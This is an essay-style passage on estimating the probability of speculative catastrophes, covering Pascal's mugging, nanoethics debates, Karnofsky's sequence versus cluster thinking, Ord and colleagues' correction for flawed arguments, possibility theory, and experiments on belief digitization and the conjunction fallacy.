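If the chance is one in a trillion, the government should drop the wheat and fund the petitioner. If it is one in a quadrillion, the petitioner's programme is the worst of the three. No evidence distinguishes these two probabilities, so the decision depends on a number that nobody can check. The petitioner can also add zeros to the number of descendants whenever the audience becomes more doubtful.

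The programme may not even help. Research on the danger might have one chance in a trillion of causing it, which would cancel the benefit. With the wheat, the government can at least compare the chances of a useful new variety and a harmful one.

Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for their wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the passer-by always maximises expected value and gives the promise some fixed probability above zero, they must hand over the wallet once the reward is large enough.

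Arguments about human extinction can involve stakes of this size. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts Bostrom's argument that, for "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians", reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's potential, and these utilitarians care about the total amount of welfare and value a gamble at its average payoff. The argument does not require the probability to be tiny, and if there is good evidence that the risk is substantial, it is no more suspicious than the case for the wheat. But with stakes so large, almost any probability will produce the same priority. An imagined future can then overwhelm the present, as Nordmann feared, even though everyone still describes it as only a possibility.

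One possible remedy is to lower the probability of a claim in proportion to the stakes it describes, so that adding zeros to the stakes no longer increases the expected value. But a person who applied this rule too rigidly could never be persuaded that anything enormous was at stake, even by good evidence. Another remedy is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. A danger with a probability of one in 100 million would then be ignored if somebody divided it into 20 equally likely versions, since each would fall below the threshold. Neither remedy affects the decision about the wheat, because 1 in 1,000 is well above any sensible threshold and the stakes are not astronomical.

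### What attention costs

In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) answered a defence much like Roache's. The editors of a book on nanoethics had written that even if advanced nanotechnology was a remote possibility, its scenarios appeared "so disruptive that they merit consideration". They thought raising an irrelevant concern would do less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores what else people could have done with the same attention.

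By then the field had a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, and Nordmann and Rip judged most of its work too futuristic. In medicine, for example, ethicists worried that nanotechnology would diagnose diseases that no doctor could treat. Nordmann and Rip pointed out that extra data do not improve diagnosis until someone establishes how they relate to a disease. Meanwhile, remote monitoring of patients received relatively little attention, though it was likely to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals.

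Nordmann and Rip accept Roache's test here, since they compare one use of attention with another, but they do not estimate the value of either use. A few neglected topics cannot show that a severe but unlikely danger deserves less attention. Their stronger point is that philosophers make an application more credible by discussing its ethics, which is why the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate. Preparing for an unlikely outcome can therefore lead people to think it likely, a harm that the simple expected-value calculation leaves out.

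The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* contrasts nanoethics with bioethics, whose subjects existed long before the discipline did. But waiting for the facts can also be risky. *Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) discusses the Collingridge dilemma: people can most easily change a technology while it is new, when they know least about its consequences. Once they know more, it may be too entrenched to change.

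### Exploring a future without predicting it

Armin Grunwald, who heads an institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe, sought a middle position. He agrees that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies if people first clarify what kind of knowledge it rests on. He calls the result explorative philosophy, whose subjects include what people know about the future and how they understand themselves. He denies that it is applied ethics, which gives guidance about actual decisions.

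Even sober assessments go beyond the available facts. Grunwald and Frigo (2026) explain in the interview *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* that researchers have no data from the future, so they must use models and theories to predict it. Since all forecasts lack direct evidence, a reasonable one must differ from a speculative one in how well people have tested its model and whether the model's assumptions hold in the case at hand.

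Later critics said that Nordmann had misunderstood what people use scenarios for. Urueña argues that Nordmann's criticism treats anticipation narrowly, as preparation based on knowledge of what may come. In one of the replies Urueña collects, Marianne Boenink says that scenarios about technology and morals are meant to emphasise how uncertain the future is, although they do so only when they are written carefully. Urueña distinguishes four approaches to the future: predictivist, strategic, exploratory and critical-hermeneutic. He favours the last, in which many different people examine how plausible and desirable an imagined future is. He thinks Nordmann's warnings strengthen the case for this approach.

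*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, a defence of speculation about computing, adds that it can bring out values and raise questions that people would otherwise miss. Speculation has these benefits whether or not the imagined future is likely, so they are not evidence that it is. Cost–benefit analysis also had critics. Ferrari (2013), in *From Nanoethics to the Normativity of Technological Visions*, described widespread dissatisfaction with a field often reduced to a checklist of concerns or a sophisticated form of risk–benefit analysis.

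### Which arguments survive

The argument from unintelligibility does not apply to most catastrophes. People can understand what it would mean for a famine to kill 10 million people, and can call it bad without a standpoint outside human nature. The argument is stronger against claims about how good a radically transformed humanity would be. Some estimates of astronomical stakes depend on such claims, because they count the welfare of future beings who may be very unlike anyone alive today.

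The argument from scarcity fails as a general rule against speculation, because the unlikely famine deserves the money if the government's figures are roughly right. Nordmann's test for a reasonable extrapolation, which is whether it underwrites research that already has funding, would not help in judging the threat from a fungus. His argument still supports requiring anyone who wants resources for a remote danger to show that the resources would do more good there than elsewhere. Expected value cannot supply that comparison when nobody can support the probability with evidence, as with the petitioner's cosmic danger.

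Roache's reply does not answer the argument from credulity when someone claims that an outcome is likely. The severity of a famine is a reason to prepare for it, but it is not evidence that the famine will happen. Her method also needs a probability, and a credulous forecaster who uses 1 in 10 when the evidence supports 1 in 100,000 will overestimate the value of the wheat by a factor of 10,000. With the correct probability, the wheat would save an expected 50 lives, so the government should build the safer roads instead.

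## Weighing one scenario against the other ways things could go

The government needed a probability of famine to choose between safer roads and resistant wheat. Forecasters often take such a number from a single argument and use it as if the argument could not be wrong. They can do better by comparing the argument with other evidence and allowing for the chance that it is flawed.

### One model or several

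In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2014, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described two ways to make a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model of the world, breaks the decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each and accepts the conclusion that follows. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one favours and weighs the results, limiting the influence of uncertain perspectives.

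Karnofsky's example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does research that might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker first estimates how many lives each saves per dollar. They halve Charity A's estimate because its costs and evidence may look better than they are, then halve it again for doubts about competence. They cut Charity B's estimate by 95% because the calculation is so speculative, then by a further 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem to favour A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record.

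These discounts leave a quarter of A's original estimate and 1/8,000 of B's. Charity B still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times A's, which can easily happen when that figure is based on a guess about how many people might one day live in space.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts but counts the calculation for B as one weak point in its favour, however large the result. Charity A has a good estimate that is unlikely to be badly wrong, the better organisation, the experts' support and the better record, so the cluster thinker chooses A. Under this approach, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

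Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one wrong probability can make the conclusion badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together supported signing up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. Ten such probabilities multiply to between 0.1% and 11%. If one of them should have been 1 in 100,000, the result is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also compares the sequence thinker to a drunk person who has a clever argument for jumping from a height and must use the same impaired judgement to decide how much to discount it.

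Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking improves decisions, not the accuracy of beliefs. Someone who picks the vaccines has not worked out how likely space colonisation is. Cluster thinking can therefore help a government choose a programme without estimating the probability of famine. It also tends to favour conventional conclusions, because he thinks that strange ones need stronger support. This is a sensible precaution against persuasive stories, but a disaster without precedent will always look strange, even when the evidence for it is good.

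Karnofsky sees several advantages in sequence thinking and suspects that the world needs more of it. It exposes assumptions so that other people can check them, lets very large stakes count, and produces ideas that contradict conventional wisdom. People who rely on it may begin with naive questions, but he thinks they eventually understand a subject more deeply. For some engineering problems, one well-tested model is enough. He first dismissed some arguments about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later found that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought. He tries to use sequence thinking to investigate a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

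### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecaster who does need a probability can put the doubt about an argument into the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

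P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

This is the law of total probability, with futures divided by whether the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

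The flaw could be in the calculation, the model or the theory behind the model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before physicists knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some critics feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied the danger, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the estimate is that small, almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the physicists have made a mistake.

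Mangano and his co-author Steven Giddings had given three arguments to guard against mistakes. Black holes of this kind should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays had been harmless, so those made in a collider could be dangerous only if they lost their charge. If both arguments are wrong, any black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the three arguments together were much stronger than any one alone.

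Ord and colleagues concluded that the collider's safety report should not be the final word. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths in order to run the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues knew of no substantive argument for a figure that low. They chose these numbers only as an illustration and did not claim that the collider was likely to do any harm.

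Experts can miss a flaw, as they did when assessing the safety of an earlier accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. One influential analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far larger than the estimated risk. The accelerator had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would have been left to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

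A flawed argument for safety is not evidence of danger. It leaves people with the probability of disaster they would have assigned without the argument, which is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But if there is no plausible way it could, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to bring disaster, and the two risks cancel out. The second half of the formula therefore needs support too, such as a physical process that could cause the harm.

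### When the argument predicts disaster

Ord and colleagues note that the same correction lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose an argument makes a catastrophe 95% likely, the argument has a 30% chance of being sound, and the risk is otherwise 2%:

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.299

The total probability of catastrophe is about 30%. Someone who adopted 95% because they found no mistake in the argument would be treating it as certainly sound. Showing that the argument is probably unsound would remove most of the estimated risk, but a 30% chance of catastrophe would still be very serious.

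The 2% should be estimated as carefully as the 95%, because it has to cover every other route to the disaster, including a repaired version of the same argument. If the argument was wrong only in a detail, the danger might remain almost as great once somebody corrected it. Replacing the 2% with 40% would raise the total to 56.5%.

### Rival futures and past cases

To use the formula, the forecaster has to estimate what happens if their favourite argument fails, which means considering other futures, such as breeders containing the wheat rust within a season. It helps to write these futures down before estimating anything and to describe them all in about the same detail. A page on the famine and a line on "something else" would make the famine easier to imagine but no more probable.

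The forecaster can then choose a reference class, and the starting probability depends on that choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that historians have records of 200 epidemics of crop disease, four of which led several countries to ban exports. A forecaster who uses all 200 starts with a 2% probability of bans. But if those four were all among the ten epidemics that hit a staple grain in several exporting countries at once, a forecaster who uses only those ten starts at 40%.

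One ban more or fewer in the smaller, closer class would change its figure by ten percentage points. A forecaster can choose the class before counting the bans, so that the answer doesn't influence the choice, and can also report the result from the other class. If the decision would be the same at 2% and at 40%, the choice of class doesn't matter. Otherwise, the forecaster should explain which features of the new epidemic make one class more suitable.

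Estimating the chance that an argument is flawed requires a similar choice. Ord and colleagues collected several error rates that could serve as starting points. The table applies five of them to the one-in-a-billion report, with a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the report is flawed, and to the 95% argument, with a risk of 2% if the argument is flawed.

| Past cases | Error rate | Starting from 1 in a billion | Starting from 95% |
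|---|---|---|---|
| Retractions among biomedical papers | 0.006% | 1 in 16 million | 95% |
| Retractions if every journal got the scrutiny of the top ones, upper estimate | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 94% |
| Wrong drug doses in hospitals, upper estimate | 2% | 1 in 50,000 | 93% |
| Flawed statistical results in two leading journals | 11% | 1 in 9,000 | 85% |
| Errors in working spreadsheets | 88% | 1 in 1,100 | 13% |

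The choice of past cases changes the first risk by a factor of about 14,000 and turns the second from near-certain to unlikely. None of the rows fits a forecast of catastrophe well. Journals retract only the worst papers, and many spreadsheet errors are presumably harmless. Such a forecast may also depend on guesses about politics or technology, which can be wrong even if every calculation is correct.

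### Unlisted futures and new evidence

Forecasters should keep some probability for futures they haven't listed, and climate scientists have done something similar. The IPCC's fifth assessment report described the range covering the middle 90% of its models' results as only "likely", a word the panel uses for a probability of roughly two-thirds or more. This left room for errors the models shared. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, regards this as an improvement but objects that it gives no information about what lies outside the range.

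New evidence helps only if it is more likely in some of the listed futures than in others. Suppose the forecaster gives export bans a 30% chance. Ministers would probably make speeches about food security either way. If they would do so in 90% of the futures with a ban and 80% of those without, the speeches raise the chance of a ban only to about 33%. But if governments would introduce export licences in 60% of the futures with a ban and only 10% of those without, the licences raise the chance from 30% to 72%. A forecaster who follows a single path may count the speeches as confirmation because they fit the story.

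Ord and colleagues suggest further checks. If a method for estimating the risk of a great disaster also predicts how often smaller ones happen, researchers can compare those predictions with the historical record. Other researchers can repeat the calculation, or see whether a different theory gives the same probability. One team can try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and each can criticise the other's work.

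### Imagining before estimating

For new dangers, listing the possible outcomes may be the hardest part. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many possible harms of advanced AI have neither happened nor been imagined. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined. Nobody can assign a probability to an event in the last group, so on this view people have to invent scenarios before they can estimate how likely they are.

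Dark speculation is modelled on an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. The government describes a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and asks the insurers to estimate their losses. In dark speculation, one group would write such stories, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate the probability and the damage. An agency would combine their figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publish the result and commission another story.

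Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically what an analyst misses by skipping the exercise. If one kind of imagined disaster would happen once a century on average and cost $50 billion each time, the expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst who would have accounted for only a fifth of that loss without the exercise would underestimate it by $400 million a year.

This result treats the underwriters' estimates as the standard, and the basic model assumes that their errors about losses average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also consider cases where the errors don't average out. If the writers and the underwriters are all too anxious, an analyst who took no part may be more accurate. Keeping the groups separate helps when the underwriters are calmer than the writers, because they can read a terrifying story and still give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues only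 propose this process and don't test whether real underwriters would behave this way.

The details of a story also make its probability hard to estimate. A bomb on one particular street corner at one particular time is extremely unlikely, so the underwriters have to treat the story as an example of a larger family, such as radioactive bombs in big cities. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter for the estimate, so the underwriters again have to choose a reference class. Writers may also favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past disasters, and they will miss some dangers however many stories they write. Carpenter and colleagues warn regulators not to impose the strictest rules just because somebody has imagined the end of the world.

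### Doing without probabilities

Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argues in *What's the worst case?* (2010) that nobody can make reliable probabilistic predictions about some systems, such as the global climate. Forecasters can describe a scenario for such a system without being able to say how likely it is. They may know only which outcomes are possible, and they need a way to justify even those possibilities.

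Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls a possibility verified when someone has shown that it is consistent with existing knowledge, and falsified when someone has shown that it is not. Climate scientists led by James Hansen, for example, ruled out the most extreme kinds of runaway greenhouse effect. Many scenarios, like the wheat war, start in neither category because nobody has checked them. Betz adds that people should plan for surprises, since their view of what is possible may be badly wrong.

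This approach is appealing partly because a probability may not show how much evidence supports it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a coin that a statistician has flipped a hundred times with a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both forecasts may be 50:50, but only the coin forecast is based on data. Possibility theory can show this difference because it scores each outcome from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), and the scores don't have to add up to 1. Heads and tails can both score 1, while a win for either team scores less. A defender of probability could reply that forecasters need only add how far new evidence might move their figure. Karnofsky means something similar when he asks whether a conclusion is robust.

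Katzav thinks the difference between an unlikely outcome and one whose likelihood is unknown matters for climate policy. Supervolcanoes are known to erupt very rarely, so a low probability of an eruption by 2100 is reasonable. There is only limited and conflicting evidence on whether collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica will add much to sea levels by then. Giving that outcome a low probability too would make the two cases look alike.

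He also warns against treating agreement between climate models as independent evidence. Around 2010, the leading models simulated a collapse this century of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents, only when researchers added about ten times the best estimate of the fresh water that caused past collapses. If the models share a fault like this, their agreement that a collapse won't happen adds little evidence. In possibility theory, a result that one model shows to be possible is still only possible if ten models produce it.

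The philosopher Corey Dethier objects that a simplified model can still be reliable, and that a probability distribution at least gives some information about extreme outcomes. Katzav replies that his complaint is that scientists usually have no reliable way to tell what a model's past successes imply about its uncertain predictions, not that models are simplified.

Forecasters who give up probabilities can't call a catastrophe either likely or unlikely. A government might then choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Under that rule, the choice depends on which outcomes count as possible, and Betz cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that deciding this matters as much as choosing the rule. When someone rejects a policy because it could end in catastrophe, an opponent can often describe an equally terrible outcome for the alternative.

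*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities when people cannot avoid a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, and doing nothing also has risks. On the earlier figures, a government that bought the resistant wheat to save as many lives as possible would be acting as if the chance of famine were above 1 in 10,000, even if nobody had stated that number.

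## Experiments on reasoning from a best guess

A forecaster who weighs several futures has to keep their doubts in mind while working out what would follow from each future. In experiments, people often fail to do this even when they have just stated their doubts.

Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, illustrate the problem with a furry animal in the distance. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it is a rabbit and a 30% chance that it is a skunk, and that 80% of rabbits hop but only 2% of skunks do. The law of total probability gives the chance that the animal will hop:

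0.80 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.566

The correct answer is therefore a little under 60%. An observer who decides that the animal is probably a rabbit, and then reasons as if it certainly were, will answer 80%. Johnson and his colleagues later called this "belief digitization", which means treating the most likely hypothesis as certain, and the others as false, when drawing further inferences.

Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross had found the same pattern in 1994. They showed people sets of coloured shapes drawn by different children and asked who had probably drawn a new triangle. Bob had drawn three of the five triangles in the sets, so nearly everyone chose Bob, with about 60% confidence. They then predicted the triangle's colour from Bob's drawings alone, ignoring the 40% chance that another child had drawn it. *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction* (Zhu and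 Murphy, 2013) reports that only about a quarter of people in experiments with such displays considered both possibilities.

### Predicting from an uncertain cause

Categories might be a special case, since an animal is either a rabbit or a skunk and can't be 70% of one. Johnson and colleagues therefore tested explanations instead. In one story, a lake has lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. Juga snails could have caused both losses, or scuta snails could have caused the loss of the sculpin and aspera snails the loss of the crayfish. People tend to prefer one cause to two, so most blame the juga snails.

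Participants then estimated the chance that the lake also had a growth of bacteria. In the baseline version, bacteria "occasionally" appear under either explanation. In the second version, bacteria "usually" appear with juga snails, and in the third, bacteria "usually" appear with the other two species. Compared with the baseline, someone who weighs both explanations should give a higher estimate in the second version and a slightly higher one in the third, while someone who treats the juga snails as an established fact will give a higher estimate only in the second.

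The table gives the average estimates across three stories of this form. It covers only the participants who consistently favoured the more likely explanation, but the results were similar when Johnson and colleagues included everyone who passed the comprehension checks.

| Experiment | "Occasionally" under both | "Usually" under the likelier explanation only | "Usually" under the rival only |
|---|---|---|---|
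| 1: participants chose an explanation | 50.7% | 71.7% | 48.5% |
| 2: participants gave each explanation a probability | 60.2% | 70.6% | 59.3% |
| 3A: participants read that the odds were about 65% to 35% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| 3B: participants also read what the two words meant in numbers | 34.3% | 64.8% | 48.0% |

In Experiment 1, changing what the rival explanation implied did not affect participants' predictions. But participants may have thought the rival so unlikely that they were right to ignore it, and having to choose one explanation may have encouraged them to stick with the one they chose. In Experiment 2, Johnson and colleagues instead asked participants for the probability of each explanation. Participants gave the rival a probability of about 34%, but changing what it implied still did not affect their predictions.

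Experiment 2 did not detect an effect of the rival explanation, but the expected effect was small. Changing what the likelier explanation implied added about 10 points to the estimate, so changing what the rival implied, with half the weight, should have added about 5. The data were about ten times as likely if the rival had no effect as under the alternative that Johnson and colleagues tested. The evidence was much weaker when they compared each person's prediction with that person's own probabilities, with the data only 1.4 times as likely if people gave the rival too little weight as if they gave it the right amount.

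Experiment 3A removed the need to judge explanations. Participants read that the lake had a 65% chance of having juga snails and a 35% chance of having scuta snails. They again ignored the less likely species, but they barely responded to the more likely one either, so this version is poor evidence about which possibilities they were using.

In Experiment 3B, participants also learned that "occasionally" meant about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%. The correct answers were roughly 20%, 59% and 41%. Participants' estimates were too high, but this time the rival raised them by 14 points, about two-thirds of what it should have. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people may treat the question as a maths problem once they have all the numbers. The numbers may also have cleared up a misunderstanding of "occasionally". The word seems to have meant little to participants in Experiment 3A,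 who put the chance of bacteria at 66% when the bacteria appeared only "occasionally" with either snail.

The difference between 3A and 3B is encouraging for forecasters. Knowing the odds of each future was not enough to make people use them, but people did much better when they also had a figure for what would happen in each one. A forecaster can write down such figures before making the final estimate.

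Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, reported eight studies, including some of the earlier results. People ignored the less plausible hypothesis whether it was more complicated, fitted the evidence less well or simply had a lower stated probability. Johnson and colleagues favour the explanation that people have trouble simulating more than one hypothetical world.

### Predicting share prices

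In *Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction*, Johnson and Hill (2017) tested reasoning about the economy, where mistakes can cost money. Participants read that a foreign government was setting its budget and that its leader, who was concerned about the distribution of wealth, was considering higher spending. On average, they thought an increase was 83% likely. They also read how the American stock market would respond to an increase or a cut.

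When the market was unlikely to rise whether spending was increased or cut, participants put the chance of a rise at 29%. Their estimate went up to 73% if an increase in spending would lift the market, but only to 30% if a cut would, although their own probabilities implied about 38% in that case. Predictions about individual companies followed the same pattern.

A 17% possibility is easy to overlook, so in another experiment Johnson and Hill told participants that analysts put the chance of a cut at 30%. Participants were asked to predict the level of a share index in three months. They predicted a rise of 0.33% when neither policy was likely to lift the market, and 0.37% when only the cut was likely to do so. Weighing both policies would have given a rise of about 1.75%.

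One objection is that people who name a single price may be giving the most likely one, which a 30% possibility would barely affect. Johnson and Hill reply that nearly everyone would have to read the question this way for the possibility to have no effect. The objection doesn't apply to their first experiment, in which participants gave a probability. Across the studies, people with more investing experience were no less prone to the error.

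### Longer chains of inference

Psychologists were studying the problem long before it was called belief digitization. Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973), in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, studied reasoning in which "the output of each previous stage becomes the input to the next stage". They found that people often treated an uncertain answer from one stage as certain in the next. Schum (1973), introducing research on the subject, described events as links in an often long chain from observations to hypotheses. At the US Army Research Institute, Johnson and Halpin (1974), in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis*, addressed the same kind of reasoning among intelligence analysts.

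The error could grow quickly in a long chain. A forecaster who treated the first two steps of the famine path as certain would give the whole path a probability of 60% instead of 21.6%. This extrapolates from the snail and share-price experiments, which had only one uncertain step before the prediction.

A different group, Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021), has since found all-or-nothing reasoning in a medical problem. In *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, they told 225 people about a trial of two early-warning tests for cancer. Six of the blood test's seven positive results had been correct, as had four of the scan's seven negative results. For a new patient, the blood test was positive and the scan negative, and it might take 20 years to find out which was correct.

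People should trust both tests slightly less after this. On Dewitt and colleagues' model, the blood test has about a 61% chance of being right this time and the scan has a 39% chance, each lower than that test's past accuracy. Many participants instead raised their estimate of the blood test's accuracy and lowered the scan's, as if they knew that the blood test was right. Many others changed neither estimate. Dewitt and colleagues argue that both groups thought they could only assume an answer or wait for certainty. The second group made the same mistake as someone who refuses to change a forecast until a danger is proved.

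This task was new, so it extends the earlier findings without repeating the original experiments. No other laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of the snail studies.

### Evidence that people consider both possibilities

The psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1991 that people weigh every category an object might belong to. Konovalova and Le Mens (2018), in *Feature inference with uncertain categorization*, argued that earlier experiments had not tested his model fairly, because their tasks broke its assumption that features are unrelated within a category. Under that assumption, if you already know that Bob made a drawing, knowing its shape doesn't help you predict its colour. In tasks that met the assumption, Anderson's model predicted people's answers better than a model that used only the likeliest category.

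In one task, participants saw the level of one hormone in an animal that could be a mouse or a rat, and predicted the level of another. The Psychonomic Society's *The uncompromising red of a Ferrari*, a commentary on the research, points out that when the animal was hard to identify, people answered with one of the two typical values, 55 or 75, rather than an average. The odds influenced which value they chose. So each prediction assumed a single animal, although the predictions together reflected both possibilities. A group of forecasters could likewise produce a sensible spread of forecasts while each of them ignored all but one future.

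Griffiths, Hayes and Newell, in *Feature-based versus category-based induction with uncertain categories*, examined the possibility that people instead ignore the categories and rely on features that tend to occur together. Someone might guess that a triangle is blue because most triangles in the display were blue, without thinking about who drew it. This may explain some results with drawings, but it is less convincing for the snail experiments, in which participants knew about the bacteria only through their causes.

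### When one of the possibilities is dangerous

Belief digitization can make people underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it. Suppose a minister is 70% sure that breeders will contain the wheat rust. The chance of famine is 5% if they succeed and 60% if they fail, so the overall chance is 21.5%. A minister who plans as if the breeders were certain to succeed will put it at 5%.

It isn't clear how often real forecasters reason from a single best guess. None of these experiments asked anyone to predict a catastrophe decades ahead. The participants, mostly online workers, spent a few minutes on invented facts, while a forecaster may study a subject for months and have critics to point out what is missing. People may also think differently when one of the possibilities frightens them.

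Zhu and Murphy tested this with 31 students. In one story, a doctor tells Brian that his sore throat is almost certainly a minor infection, but there is a small chance that it is a cold or, in the version other students read, throat cancer. Across ten such stories, a dangerous alternative raised the estimated probability of its consequences, such as surgery, from 23% to 32%. A harmless alternative raised the estimated probability of its consequences, such as a fever, by only 2 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. So the students did take the alternative into account when it was alarming, even though they still thought it less likely.

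The result was different when Zhu and Murphy made the danger the most likely possibility. The doctor now said that Brian probably had cancer, but many students decided that he had a cold or an infection. Across the stories, students accepted the dangerous possibility as the most likely only 34% of the time, and only 47% after Zhu and Murphy rewrote the stories to make them more believable. They may have been reasoning wishfully or relying on the fact that throat cancer is rare. People can therefore pay more attention to a frightening outcome than to a harmless one of similar probability, yet still resist the claim that it is the most likely.

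### Is it reasonable to commit to one hypothesis?

People do somewhat better when they have to choose what to do. *Decision making under uncertain categorization* (Chen, Ross and Murphy, 2014) described a professor who can bring one careers book to a meeting but has forgotten which student she is seeing. There is a 65% chance that the student is studying science and a 35% chance that the student is studying business. The Smith book is useful to 87% of science students and 3% of business students, while the Jones book is useful to 66% of science students and 86% of business students. Smith is better for a science student, the more likely case, but Jones is the better choice overall because it has a 73% chance of being useful, compared with 58% for Smith.

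In problems like this, participants chose the equivalent of the Jones book 70% of the time. Some were probably just averaging the figures, because 34% still chose it when the student was almost certain to be studying science and Smith was the better choice. But the odds clearly influenced many of them.

Committing to one hypothesis also has a practical defence. Johnson and Hill think most people may be unable to carry every uncertainty through a long chain of reasoning. If people can follow only one possibility, the most likely one is the best choice.

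Computer simulations support a limited version of this defence. In *Benefits of Commitment in Hierarchical Inference*, Qiu, Luu and Stocker compared two ways for a simulated observer to estimate a quantity that could belong to either of two categories. One method weighed both categories, and the other picked the more likely one and ignored the other. Weighing both was more accurate overall as long as the evidence stayed intact. But picking one was more accurate when the observer was very likely to pick correctly (above 81% in one version). It could also be more accurate overall if the evidence faded from memory before the observer made the estimate, because the early choice preserved some of the lost information.

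These advantages matter less to someone writing a forecast, who can keep the evidence on paper and use a spreadsheet to carry the probabilities through all eight branches of the three-step famine forecast. The simulations also scored ordinary errors of estimation, where greater accuracy on some occasions can offset a large miss on another. Being slightly more accurate in other cases does little to make up for neglecting the possibility of a famine that kills 10 million people.

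## Experiments on how describing a scenario changes its judged probability

In the experiments on belief digitization, people made errors when reasoning from possibilities they had already been given. Psychologists have also varied the description of a future event, for example by adding a cause or dividing the event into parts, and compared the probabilities people gave.

### Adding a cause to a forecast

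In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

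These figures violate the conjunction rule, under which adding an event to a forecast can never make it more probable. If the chance of a suspension was 0.14%, the chance of both an invasion and a suspension could be no higher, but the forecasters' average estimate for both was more than three times that.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with other events. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

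| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Soviet Union invades Poland, and they suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

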